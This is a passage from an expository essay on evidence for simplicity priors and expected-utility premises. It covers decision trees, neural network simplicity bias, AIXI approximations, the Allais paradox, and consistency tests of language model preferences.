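The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, criticise Legg and Hutter for giving simpler environments higher probability in their measure of intelligence. They know of no solid foundation for treating a simple environment or hypothesis as more probable than a complex one. They argue that science suggests simplicity and complexity "co-exist throughout our physical, biological, and social universe". For example, particles combine into molecules and galaxies, cells into mammals, and people into firms and nations. They also ask why a scientist should pick one hypothesis by its simplicity instead of reporting what all the plausible ones predict.

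A simplicity prior is compatible with a world that contains both simple and complex things. It can give 8-bit and 20-bit programs the same total weight and still favour each 8-bit program over each 20-bit one, because there are 4,096 times as many 20-bit programs. Many of Dominitz and Manski's examples also consist of simple parts that combine repeatedly, and a short program may be able to describe that process even if the result looks complicated. The universal prior also keeps every hypothesis that fits the data, so their objection to picking a single one does not apply to it.

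Their demand for a foundation is harder to meet. The measurements show that the data people collect are very far from a random draw, and that simple forms are unusually common among some molecules. But none of these studies counts natural sources by the length of their shortest programs, which is what the universal prior's weights depend on.

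## Experiments with learning systems

Researchers can test whether learners that favour simple hypotheses predict better than learners that do not, even though nobody can count natural sources by the length of their programs. The cleanest test changes only the strength of the preference for simplicity and measures how well the learner predicts unseen data.

### Decision trees

Much of the early evidence came from decision trees, which classify an item through a series of questions about it. In the 1990s most programs for building them favoured small trees, and their designers often cited Occam's razor as the reason. Patrick Murphy and Michael Pazzani (1994), in *Exploring the Decision Forest*, tested this preference on problems small enough for a parallel computer to construct every tree consistent with the training data. On many of the problems, the smaller trees were on average less accurate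 on new items than slightly larger ones.

Geoffrey Webb (1996), in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, enlarged decision trees built by the standard program C4.5 without changing how they classified any training item. Suppose a leaf labels all green fruit over 100 grams as ripe, but the green fruit in the training data all weigh between 100 and 150 grams, so there is no direct evidence about heavier green fruit. If the heavier fruit of other colours are mostly unripe, Webb's procedure may add a test for whether the fruit weighs more than 150 grams, and label the heavier green fruit unripe. The new leaf contains no training items, so the tree fits the data as well as before.

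On a variety of common learning tasks, the enlarged trees were more accurate on average than the originals. This is direct evidence against one precise version of Occam's razor, that when two trees fit the data equally well, the one with fewer nodes predicts better. It does not show that complexity is useful in itself, because Webb added questions only where another principle supported them, that similar items tend to belong to the same class. Questions added at random would presumably not have helped.

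In *Message Length as an Effective Ockham's Razor in Decision Tree Induction* (2001), Scott Needham and David Dowe replied that the number of nodes is a poor measure of simplicity. They instead used the length of a message that describes the tree and then uses it to encode the classes of the training items. Two trees with the same number of nodes can have messages of very different lengths. For example, specifying which attribute a node tests takes two bits if there are four attributes, but about ten if there are a thousand. They found that trees that were simpler by this measure did tend to predict better.

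This reply relies on message length, which Chris Wallace and David Boulton had proposed as a general criterion in 1968, long before Webb's experiments. It is therefore stronger than changing the measure after every bad result, which would make the case for simplicity impossible to refute. But the exchange shows that the choice of measure can decide whether simplicity appears to help or harm. The invariance theorem does not rule this out, because its constant may be larger than the length of a tree's whole description.

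### Reading a prior from random networks

A neural network computes its output through layers of simple units, and adjustable numbers called weights determine how strongly each unit affects the next. Training changes the weights until the outputs match the labels in the training data. Modern networks often have far more weights than training examples, so they could fit the same data in an enormous number of ways, most of which would predict new cases badly. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) argue that networks still predict well because they are strongly biased towards simple functions.

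The researchers studied networks that learn Boolean functions of seven bits. Such a function gives a label of 0 or 1 to each of 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. To find a network's prior, they set its weights at random, recorded which function it computed, and repeated this 100 million times. They measured a function's complexity by writing its 128 labels as a string and applying a Lempel–Ziv compression method of the kind Dingle and colleagues used for RNA and other systems. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones.

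Earlier studies had found the same bias towards simplicity but had no good way of changing it, so some other property could have explained the networks' success. Mingard and colleagues used networks with tanh units, in which raising the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8 weakened the bias. The same change had almost no effect in networks with the more common ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged.

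The researchers then trained both versions of the network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit each training set, and a learner that picks among them at random gets about half of the test inputs right. When the target function was simple, the strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one. The difference shrank as the target became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex targets.

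The weakly biased network still gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability. That was not enough, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. A rough calculation shows how this matters. Suppose there are 2^K functions of complexity K, and the prior gives each of them a weight proportional to 2^(−aK), where a is the strength of the bias. A function unrelated to the target matches all 64 training labels by chance with probability 2^(−64). The unrelated functions of complexity K that survive training therefore have a total weight of

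2^K · 2^(−aK) · 2^(−64) = 2^((1−a)K − 64)

If a = 1, the surviving wrong functions have the same total weight at every level of complexity, and their weights across levels 0 to 128 add up to about 2^(−57). A target of complexity 30 has a weight of 2^(−30), which is more than 100 million times as much. If a = ½, the target's weight is 2^(−15), but the surviving wrong functions of complexity 128 alone have a total weight of 1, about 33,000 times as much. A target of complexity 100 is outweighed even if a = 1, because its weight is only 2^(−100).

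In the experiment, the strongly biased network came close to a = 1. With random weights, it produced simple and complex functions about equally often, although complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. Mingard and colleagues also multiplied each network's prior by an estimate of how well functions of each complexity fit the data. The result closely matched the complexities of the functions that training found, which suggests that the prior mattered more than the details of the training method.

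In a further test, the learner had to discard every function above a fixed complexity limit. A limit below the target's complexity usually prevented a perfect fit. As the limit rose above that point, an unbiased learner made steadily more errors, while the strongly biased network's errors hardly changed. A strong enough preference for simplicity therefore had the same effect as a ban on complex functions, but did not require knowing the right limit in advance.

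The pattern was similar with images. Networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs became less accurate as the range of their starting weights widened. When the researchers replaced a quarter or half of the digit labels with wrong ones, which made the target more complex, the advantage of the strongly biased networks shrank.

This is the best controlled of the experiments on simplicity. However, Mingard and colleagues could weaken the networks' bias towards simplicity but not strengthen it much, so they could not show that its natural strength is best. Changing the spread of the weights may also affect more than this bias. And because the researchers chose the Boolean targets, the results don't show how often simple targets occur. Averaged over all 2¹²⁸ targets, the two networks and the random learner would do equally badly.

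Mingard and colleagues see a similarity to Solomonoff's theory, since both keep all hypotheses but give exponentially more weight to simple ones. Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison helps. In his view, they found that certain networks behave as if they had a prior resembling the one behind Lempel–Ziv, a popular compression method. He regards this as an interesting fact about a particular bias, and as a starting point for asking which kinds of data suit it. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures of complexity, which makes it less likely that the finding depends on Lempel–Ziv compression. But the finding still concerns a few practical measures that people already find natural, and an artificial, "gruesome" measure would not have given the same result.

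### Tasks where a weaker bias does better

Damien Teney and colleagues looked for tasks where weakening a network's bias towards simplicity helps. There should be none if real tasks are always simple in the way that networks favour. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), they found that the bias of untrained networks comes from components such as ReLU units, and that one can build networks with a bias towards almost any level of complexity. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), they used an automatic search to design the units' response separately for each task.

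On image classification, the search produced units almost identical to the standard ones. On several other kinds of task, it found units that biased the network towards more complex functions and made it more accurate. These tasks included tabular data, numerical prediction and some small algorithmic problems, several of which networks have long struggled with. The search could have strengthened or weakened the bias, so it tests the bias's natural strength more fairly than Mingard and colleagues could. However, some of the gain may come from tuning the units to the task rather than from the added complexity.

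The result for tables is compatible with the finding of Goldblum and colleagues that the labels of most tabular datasets are compressible, because labels can be much simpler than random ones and still be more complex than the functions that a standard network favours.

The right strength of bias may also depend on how much data the learner has. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest two-part description of its training labels. The first part describes a predictor and takes L bits. The second corrects the predictor's mistakes and takes some number of bits per label. If D is the number of bits per label beyond the unavoidable minimum, a simple predictor 1 gives way to a more complex but more accurate predictor 2 when the number of examples passes

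N = (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂)

For instance, if the complex predictor takes 2,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.4 bits per label, the switch to it should come at 5,000 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to classify images of handwritten digits as low or high. Colour was an easy but unreliable clue, because it was linked to the label in only some of the settings that produced the images. The networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and switched to the digit's shape when trained on more. In other experiments, the images also carried small watermarks that predicted the label well in the training settings, but a network had to memorise many separate patterns to use them. The networks relied on shape at first and switched to the watermarks once they had enough data, which made the networks less reliable in new settings.

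Across versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. A preference for simplicity therefore helped when the reliable clue was simpler than the alternative and hurt when it was more complex. More data could make the same network better or worse at handling new conditions.

Marty and colleagues estimated how many bits a clue takes to describe by training networks on data in which only that clue was informative, and adding up the extra loss before the networks had learned it. By this measure, a clue is simple if such a network learns it from few examples. It is therefore not very surprising that networks first adopt the clues they learn fastest, although predicting the switching points so accurately is more impressive. The experiment supports the idea that networks act like compressors that use their own code, but it does not show that this code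 matches any independent standard of simplicity.

Michael Timothy Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, recommends choosing the weakest hypothesis that gets the training examples right, regardless of its description length. A hypothesis is weaker, in his terms, if it rules out fewer possibilities. He proves that if all tasks in his framework are equally likely, no other criterion does at least as well as weakness on every task and better on some. In experiments with binary arithmetic, the weakest hypotheses worked on the full task between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest ones.

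The theorem depends on treating all tasks as equally likely, and a defender of simplicity has no reason to accept this. Bennett's tasks differ from the labellings in the no-free-lunch theorems, so the compression results do not directly refute his assumption, but they make it less plausible for real data. The experiments do show that the shortest hypothesis in a given language may be a bad choice, even on problems with very regular answers. But weakness also depends on the language, because the number of possibilities a hypothesis leaves open depends on which ones the learner can express.

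### Networks that fit their data perfectly

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on images with random labels. The networks learned the labels almost perfectly, although there was no pattern to find. With the true labels, the same networks also fitted the training data almost perfectly, and they predicted new images well. Fitting the data completely and still predicting well is known as benign interpolation. It often occurs even when some of the labels are wrong.

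Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, explain why this is a problem for the usual mathematical defence of simplicity. That defence applies to a whole class of hypotheses. Suppose a learner chooses from 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, and a bad hypothesis is one that is wrong on at least 10% of new cases. A given bad hypothesis fits 1,000 independent training examples with a probability of at most 0.9^1,000. The probability that any bad hypothesis in the class fits them all is therefore at most

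2¹⁰⁰ × 0.9^1,000 ≈ 2 × 10^(−16)

If the learner finds a hypothesis that fits, it is almost certainly a good one.

The calculation uses only the number of hypotheses, so it would give the same result for 2¹⁰⁰ extremely complicated hypotheses, provided the learner chose them before seeing the data. Simple hypotheses are a convenient choice because there are few of them, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, but the proof does not depend on their simplicity. It also does not assume that the world is simple. It shows that a hypothesis in the class that fits the data is unlikely to be bad, but does not guarantee that any of them will fit.

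Networks that can fit random labels have no such limit on their class of hypotheses, so the calculation gives no useful guarantee for them. Researchers have proposed instead that training selects a particularly simple function from those that fit. Some define a simple function as one that varies smoothly, others as one with small weights or low Kolmogorov complexity. Mingard and colleagues offer an account of this type.

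Sterkenburg and colleagues object that these accounts use the word "simplicity" to fill a gap in the argument. They know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual function to good prediction in the way that classical theory does for classes of functions. The explanation must therefore also assume that simple functions are the right ones for the task. This criticism seems correct when applied to any claim that Occam's razor alone explains the success of networks. It does not count against Mingard and colleagues' experimental result, because weakening the bias makes networks worse on simple targets whatever the bias is called.

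A mathematical result from 2026 connects the size of the weights to program length. Many training methods push weights towards zero, which often improves prediction. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers networks that apply the same layers repeatedly, have unlimited working memory and store each weight with a fixed precision δ. Such a network can simulate any Turing machine. He proves that the smallest weights with which it can compute a function f satisfy

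min Σ |θᵢ|^p / δ^p ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

where the θᵢ are the weights and p is any fixed number of at least 1. The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

The logarithm comes from the positions of the weights. With limited precision, each weight can store only a few bits in its value, but its position among many zeros carries much more information. A list of the non-zero weights and their positions gives a program that simulates the network, so a network with small weights computes a function with a short program. Conversely, a network can store any program in the pattern of its non-zero weights and run it. If we apply the formula directly, a function with a complexity of a million bits needs about 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest possible size.

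The theorem concerns the best possible network, which training may never find, and does not determine which function is correct. Musat derives a bound on prediction errors from the size of the weights. This is a version of the counting argument above, using a code that gives each network a description in advance. The bound is useful only if a network with small weights fits the data. For a network with 50,000 of the smallest weights, the main term alone is about 780,000, so the bound becomes informative only with millions of examples.

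Musat also asked whether choosing the weights at random would reproduce the universal prior, and his partial answer is no. If we choose every weight independently from the same distribution and let the network grow without limit, either networks with small weights become vanishingly rare or almost all networks never produce any output. This does not contradict Mingard and colleagues, whose networks had a fixed size and did not run in loops, but it shows that we cannot simply extend their result to machines that run arbitrary programs.

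### Agents and predictors built to approximate the ideal

Other researchers have tried to build usable versions of AIXI and of Solomonoff's predictor. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), Joel Veness and colleagues presented the first version of AIXI that a computer could run, usually called MC-AIXI. It considers only rules that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, rather than all programs. It also plans by sampling possible futures at random instead of examining every one, and spends more time on actions that have looked promising so far.

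The prediction method, context tree weighting, comes from data compression. A rule has the form of a tree. It may use one fixed forecast, or it may look at the last bit and use a different forecast after a 0 than after a 1, or it may look further back in some cases. At each point where a tree could look one bit further back, an imaginary coin flip determines whether it does. The prior probability of a tree is the probability that the coin flips produce it, so smaller trees get more weight. The weighted average over all trees follows from a short formula. If s is a string of recent bits, then

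P(s) = ½ · P_stop(s) + ½ · P(0s) · P(1s)

Here P(s) is the probability the mixture gives to all the bits that have followed s so far. P_stop(s) is the probability that a single forecast, learned from how often 0 and 1 have followed s, gives to the same bits. The other term splits the cases by the bit that came before s. For trees that look back at most five bits, the formula averages over 458,330 trees while storing at most 63 sets of counts.

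Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small mazes and simple games, including noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker, and rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent. They did not give it the rules, so it learned to play by trial and error. The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent saw only part of its surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a pill that made them worth catching.

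These results show that an agent with AIXI's general structure can learn several different tasks. They do not show how much its simplicity prior contributed, because Veness and colleagues compared it with other learning agents, not with a version that weighted the same trees differently. For trees that look back at most five bits, the regret bound suggests that the choice of weights would hardly matter after a few thousand observations. Equal weights would limit the loss relative to any tree to about 19 bits, while the coin-flip weights limit it to 1 bit for the smallest tree and 31 bits for the largest.

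With trees that look back up to 20 bits, the limit on the loss for equal weights rises above 600,000 bits, while the limit for the smallest tree under the coin-flip prior is still only 1 bit. A useful guarantee then requires very uneven weights. Giving more weight to small trees is the easiest choice, though here too a fixed penalty on the smallest ones would add only a fixed number of bits to the loss. MC-AIXI's success therefore supports a broad preference for small trees over equal weights, but it provides little evidence about the exact weights.

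Later work has mostly changed the hypotheses. In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022), Samuel Yang-Zhao and colleagues replaced the most recent bits with features of the history described in formal logic. They tested the agent on controlling simulated epidemics in large contact networks. This would be very difficult for an agent that looks only at recent bits, so the choice of features gives the agent a great deal of knowledge about the task.

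In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to imitate Solomonoff's predictor. They ran randomly generated programs on a universal machine and trained the networks to predict each next symbol of the output. Suppose that, of the random programs whose output begins with 0101, three quarters continue with 0. Giving 0 a probability of 0.75 then minimises the average log loss. A network that minimises its loss on such data therefore learns to make the same forecasts as the universal prior for that machine, although limits on the programs' running time and the network's capacity keep the match from being exact.

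The experiments used several types of network, including the transformers that underlie current language models. The networks were trained and tested on the output of random programs, on simpler statistical sources, and on pattern problems from formal language theory. Larger networks generally did better. More importantly, networks trained only on the output of random programs could also make useful predictions on the other sources.

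The researchers generated the new random programs from a simplicity prior, so good performance on them is not evidence for that prior. The transfer to other sources is more informative, although people designed those sources too and could describe them briefly. In *Universal Pre-Training by Iterated Random Computation* (2025), Peter Bloem trained networks on the output of random computations and then tested them on real data. The networks could predict some of this data without further training, and when trained on it they learned faster and generalised better. Random computations therefore produce some of the regularities found in at least some real data. Showing that the preference for short programs is responsible would require comparing these networks with others trained on equally varied output from programs weighted differently.

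### Sterkenburg's objection about approximation

The success of these systems is not good evidence for the ideal they approximate, because any computable method counts as an approximation of that ideal if we choose a reference machine that runs only that method within the limits we set. Sterkenburg makes the same point in reply to the "gold standard" defence.

A predictor that always expects the opposite of the previous bit will still predict a 1 after a million 0s in a row. With some choices of machine, the restricted version of Solomonoff's theory makes exactly the same predictions. If MC-AIXI's success supported the theory because MC-AIXI approximates it, this predictor's failure would count against the theory for the same reason. Neither result is evidence for or against the theory unless we first limit the choice of machine.

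Sterkenburg accepts that Solomonoff's work may have inspired researchers, which is a question about their psychology. But he denies that they can learn from the theory which approximations to build, except that they should include as many hypotheses as possible and give more weight to simple ones, and the theory doesn't specify how to measure simplicity.

One reply is that the experiments are meaningful tests because Veness and Grau-Moya chose ordinary machines, not artificial ones, before seeing the results. The reply is sound, but the experiments then test particular priors, such as the coin-flip prior over trees, against whatever alternatives the researchers include. A good result supports the tested prior on that kind of task, and would do so even if nobody had connected that prior with Solomonoff.

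### From better predictions to a simple world

The experiments bear most directly on the claim about methods, out of the three claims about simplicity. Mingard and colleagues provide good evidence that a strong preference for simple functions, by a fixed and familiar measure, improves prediction when the target is simple by that measure. Teney and colleagues provide evidence that such a preference can reduce accuracy on other tasks. Experiments cannot refute the claim that short codes are a way of writing down a prior, because it is a theorem.

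The claim that simple hypotheses are true more often is harder to test. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the success of networks on many scientific problems must reflect "something deep about the structure of the natural world". If a network with a known bias does well on real photographs, the labels of those photographs probably suit that bias. But Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this reasoning infers a simple world from successful learning, while researchers want to use the world's simplicity to explain the success. That explanation would be circular if the success of networks were our only evidence that the world is simple.

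They consider two other explanations. One is that people may collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns for a network to find, which is the selection problem that also affects compressed datasets. The other is that the bias may suit particular domains, for reasons specific to each. They discuss work by Robert Batterman and James Woodward, who argue that networks succeed on photographs because real images have characteristic statistical correlations over many scales. "Simplicity" may not be the right word for these correlations, and other kinds of data need not have them.

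The results on images and tables fit the local explanation best. If simple hypotheses had the same advantage everywhere, a single strength of bias towards them should have worked well on both. To test the general claim, researchers would have to choose tasks by a sampling rule fixed in advance and compare networks with several strengths of bias on all of them. So far they have mostly used tasks that other people already considered worth studying.

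## Evidence on the premises about the agent: choice experiments and embedded agents

A computable world and a good prior would let AIXI forecast well, but its choices also depend on the premises that the agent maximises its expected total reward and is separate from its environment. The reward premise seems easy to test because researchers can observe the choices of people and AI systems. No physical agent satisfies the separation premise, so the evidence on it concerns how large an error it introduces.

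### The axioms behind expected reward

In the study of agents that learn from rewards, the general form of the reward premise is the reward hypothesis. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed this hypothesis, which holds that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which goals this covers. They treat a goal as a preference between prospects, where a prospect assigns probabilities to histories of observations and actions.

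Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work of the 1940s:

- **Completeness:** for any prospects A and B, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** A is at least as good as B exactly when a chance p of A, and otherwise C, is at least as good as a chance p of B, and otherwise C.
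- **Continuity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

An agent meets all four conditions if and only if it ranks prospects by the average of some utility function u, which may depend on the whole history in any way. To replace this function with a separate reward for each step, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

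Suppose the step is a wait in a queue, followed by a good or a bad meal, and γ = 1. One coin flip gives either a wait and then the good meal, or the bad meal at once. Another gives either the good meal at once, or a wait and then the bad meal. The agent must be indifferent between these two flips, since each contains the same meals and the same chance of a wait. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if its utility has the form

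u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step t and h is the rest of the history. AIXI's plain sum of rewards is the case γ = 1.

Some reasonable goals violate these axioms. Suppose a delivery company wants the highest average profit from plans that use at most one unit of energy on average. Plan A earns 5 and uses 1 unit, plan B earns 10 and uses 2, and plan C earns nothing and uses nothing. The company prefers A to B because B uses too much energy. But if it flips a coin to choose between B and C, it earns 5 and uses 1 unit on average, while a coin flip between A and C earns 2.5 on average. The company prefers the mixture with B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with limits of this kind can also violate continuity.

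*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no reward based only on the current step can express certain tasks. One such task is to take different actions in two situations, regardless of which action goes with which. This goal violates temporal γ-indifference because the value of the second action depends on the first. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) also questions completeness, since some people think that values such as happiness and justice cannot be compared. The reward hypothesis therefore substantially restricts goals, but it does not yet predict any particular choice.

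### From preferences to purchases

The axioms cover preferences between all possible prospects, but an observer sees only a few choices. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that some axioms, such as continuity, have no content for a finite set of options. The others can be tested only if we assume that the chooser's preferences stay the same between observations and that we have described the options correctly.

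Economists have developed such tests for purchases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces them from Paul Samuelson's 1938 work to a theorem Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. Suppose bread costs 2 and milk costs 1, and someone buys two loaves and one bottle, written (2, 1). Later, bread costs 1 and milk costs 2, and the same person buys one loaf and two bottles, (1, 2).

| Prices of bread and milk | Cost of (2, 1) | Cost of (1, 2) | Purchase |
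|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 5 | 4 | (2, 1) |
| (1, 2) | 4 | 5 | (1, 2) |

The first time, the buyer chose (2, 1) but could have bought (1, 2) and had money left for more of both goods. If more is always better, the buyer must strictly prefer (2, 1) to (1, 2). By the same reasoning, the second purchase implies the opposite preference, so no stable utility function that increases with both goods can explain both purchases.

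Afriat's condition rules out such contradictions in chains of any length. If a series of purchases shows that bundle x is at least as good as bundle y, then x must not have cost less than y when the buyer chose y. Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases meets this condition if and only if some continuous, increasing utility function explains all of them. Equivalently, we must be able to find a utility U and a positive number λ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

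U_s − U_t ≤ λ_t × (cost of bundle s − cost of bundle t, at the prices of purchase t)

In the example, this gives U₂ − U₁ ≤ −λ₁ and U₁ − U₂ ≤ −λ₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when λ₁ and λ₂ are positive.

A common index measures how far purchases are from meeting the condition. We count a bundle as affordable only if it costs at most a fraction e of what the buyer spent, and the index is the largest e for which the contradiction disappears. Here the index is 0.8, because each time the rejected bundle cost four-fifths of what the buyer spent. Andrews warns that the index can equal 1 even when the condition fails, if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one.

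Some data cannot violate the condition. If prices stay the same and only the buyer's income rises, the buyer could not have afforded the later bundle earlier, so even random purchases pass. A good score is therefore weak evidence of consistency unless the budgets overlap enough to reveal inconsistent choices. Passing also supports only the claim that the buyer maximises some utility function. Checking whether people rank uncertain prospects by their average utility requires a test of the independence axiom.

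### The Allais experiment

The French economist Maurice Allais devised such a test in the early 1950s. Imagine a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, one of which is drawn at random. The prizes are in millions of francs.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A guarantees a fortune, but prefer D to C, because the chances of winning are almost equal and D's prize is much larger. If they maximise expected utility, the first preference implies

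u(100) > 0.01 u(0) + 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100)

and subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides gives

0.11 u(100) > 0.01 u(0) + 0.10 u(500)

The second preference implies

0.90 u(0) + 0.10 u(500) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives

0.01 u(0) + 0.10 u(500) > 0.11 u(100)

The two results contradict each other whatever numbers we choose for u, as the table shows. A and B give the same prize as each other for tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. By the independence axiom, those tickets should not affect either choice. On the remaining tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D.

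The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested a version with smaller sums in *Prospect Theory* (1979). They offered 72 people a choice between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, and 82% chose the certain sum. They also offered a choice between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500, and 83% chose the larger prize. A majority chose both the certain sum and the larger prize, which no expected-utility maximiser would do.

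A person who values the second million less than the first can avoid most gambles and still maximise expected utility, because u need not rise in proportion to money. The Allais choices, however, are inconsistent with every possible u, so risk aversion does not explain them. The premise is therefore false as a description of how people choose in at least some simple situations.

### Whether the axioms survive as norms

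One defence of the axioms is that they are norms, so a person who violates them is making a mistake. Bowling and colleagues take a similar position when they separate people's goals from their behaviour in pursuing them. The usual argument for transitivity as a norm is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a little for each improvement, can pay three times and end up with the option they started with. A similar argument for independence needs further assumptions about how a person plans a sequence of choices.

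The statistician Leonard Savage, a leading defender of the axioms, made the inconsistent choices himself when he first met the problem. After arranging the prizes by ticket number, he decided he had made a mistake and changed one of his answers. If everyone did the same on reflection, that would give the norm some support. But in 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for and against the axiom, and most of those who had violated it continued to do so. Such experiments can show whether people accept a norm after thinking about it, though widespread acceptance would not prove the norm is right.

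The other defence is to describe the outcomes in more detail. Winning nothing may feel much worse after turning down a certain 100 million. If we write 0* for this outcome, the first inequality contains u(0*) and the second contains u(0), so they no longer conflict. Someone who finds 0* bad enough can make both Allais choices and still maximise expected utility.

This answer is plausible, but the same method can make any behaviour look consistent. If we treat bread bought on Monday and bread bought on Tuesday as different goods, the purchases in the bread and milk example become consistent. We can even include the choice itself in the outcome and give a utility of 1 to "doing what the agent in fact does" and 0 to everything else. Any policy maximises this utility, including one that picks actions at random from a fixed table. The premise then fits every possible observation, so it predicts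 nothing.

The premise is testable only if we fix the description of outcomes before seeing the choices, just as a fair comparison of simplicity priors requires fixing the code in advance. The philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This restores some content to the axioms, but we must first judge which preferences are rational.

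A specific redescription can also have testable consequences. Suppose people make the inconsistent choices because they dislike learning that the other option would have won. With the tickets arranged as in the table, ticket 1 causes the same regret after choosing D as after choosing B, because the other option would have paid 100 million in both cases. People who see the table and know that they will learn the ticket number should then stop making the inconsistent choices. If they continue, this form of regret does not explain those choices.

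An agent like AIXI receives its reward as a number in its percepts, so its designer has already fixed what counts as a good outcome. No experiment is needed to show that it maximises expected reward, because it does so by construction. It is an open question whether any fixed utility function describes the choices of people, or of systems that learned their behaviour from data.

### Consistency tests on language models

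Researchers have recently studied this question in language models, which can answer thousands of choice problems cheaply. In an early test described by Andrews, GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods in tasks about risk, time, social preferences and food. Its average score on the index described above was over 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's scores in comparable experiments. Andrews notes that the test used only two goods and relatively few budgets, so it may have missed inconsistencies that a richer test would reveal.

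*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also found consistent choices. In its experiment, seven models chose between pairs of outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries or policies. The researchers used some of the choices to fit a utility for each outcome, then used those utilities to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic.

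Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation. No model violated the rule that a higher return with less risk is better. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the scores for transitivity ranged from 0.857 to 1.000. The models did much worse when offered a third investment clearly inferior to one of the others. Adding it should not change the relative odds of choosing the original two, but scores on this test ranged from 0.122 to 0.920.

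The last property, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, concerns adding options to a menu. The independence axiom in the Allais problem has a similar name but concerns mixing lotteries, so low scores on the last property are not evidence that the models make the Allais choices.

Buchanan and Foster also asked each model to choose between two identical investments. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means treating both labels equally, so the order or label of the options largely determined their answers. To remove this effect from the transitivity test, the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

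Averaging can make choices look more consistent than they are, as Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) show in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They gave five models pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which violation was worse. The stories covered seven types of violation. The five models, six levels of severity and two orders of presentation gave 60 sets of choices. The researchers read the probability of each answer from the model's first output token instead of sampling answers.

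In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers fitted a single ranking of the seven violations. Every answer that fitted the ranking had a probability of at least 90% in only 8 sets. In another test, 13 sets were compatible with a model switching at random between several consistent rankings.

Even the weakest of these results is far from chance. Seven items form 21 pairs, which allow 2²¹ patterns of answers, and only 5,040 of those patterns fit a ranking. A model that chose at random in each pair would pass about once in 416 sets. But reversing the order of the two stories changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok placed physical harm first in one order and second from last in the other. If the pairs followed a consistent order, a model that always picked the first story could pass the weakest test without comparing moral values.

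When Wasson and colleagues averaged over severity and order, four of the five models seemed to have a stable ranking, and the four rankings were almost the same. For three of these models, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Averaging may also partly explain Buchanan and Foster's high transitivity scores, although it is also easier to choose consistently between two numbers for return and risk than between moral wrongs.

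*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests the common explanation that inconsistent answers are random noise around one true ranking. Under noise models of this type, a language model that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. On every dataset, the language models broke this rule more often than a single ranking with independent noise could explain. This is consistent with the 94.4% accuracy in the earlier experiment, since one ranking can predict most choices and still get the probabilities wrong.

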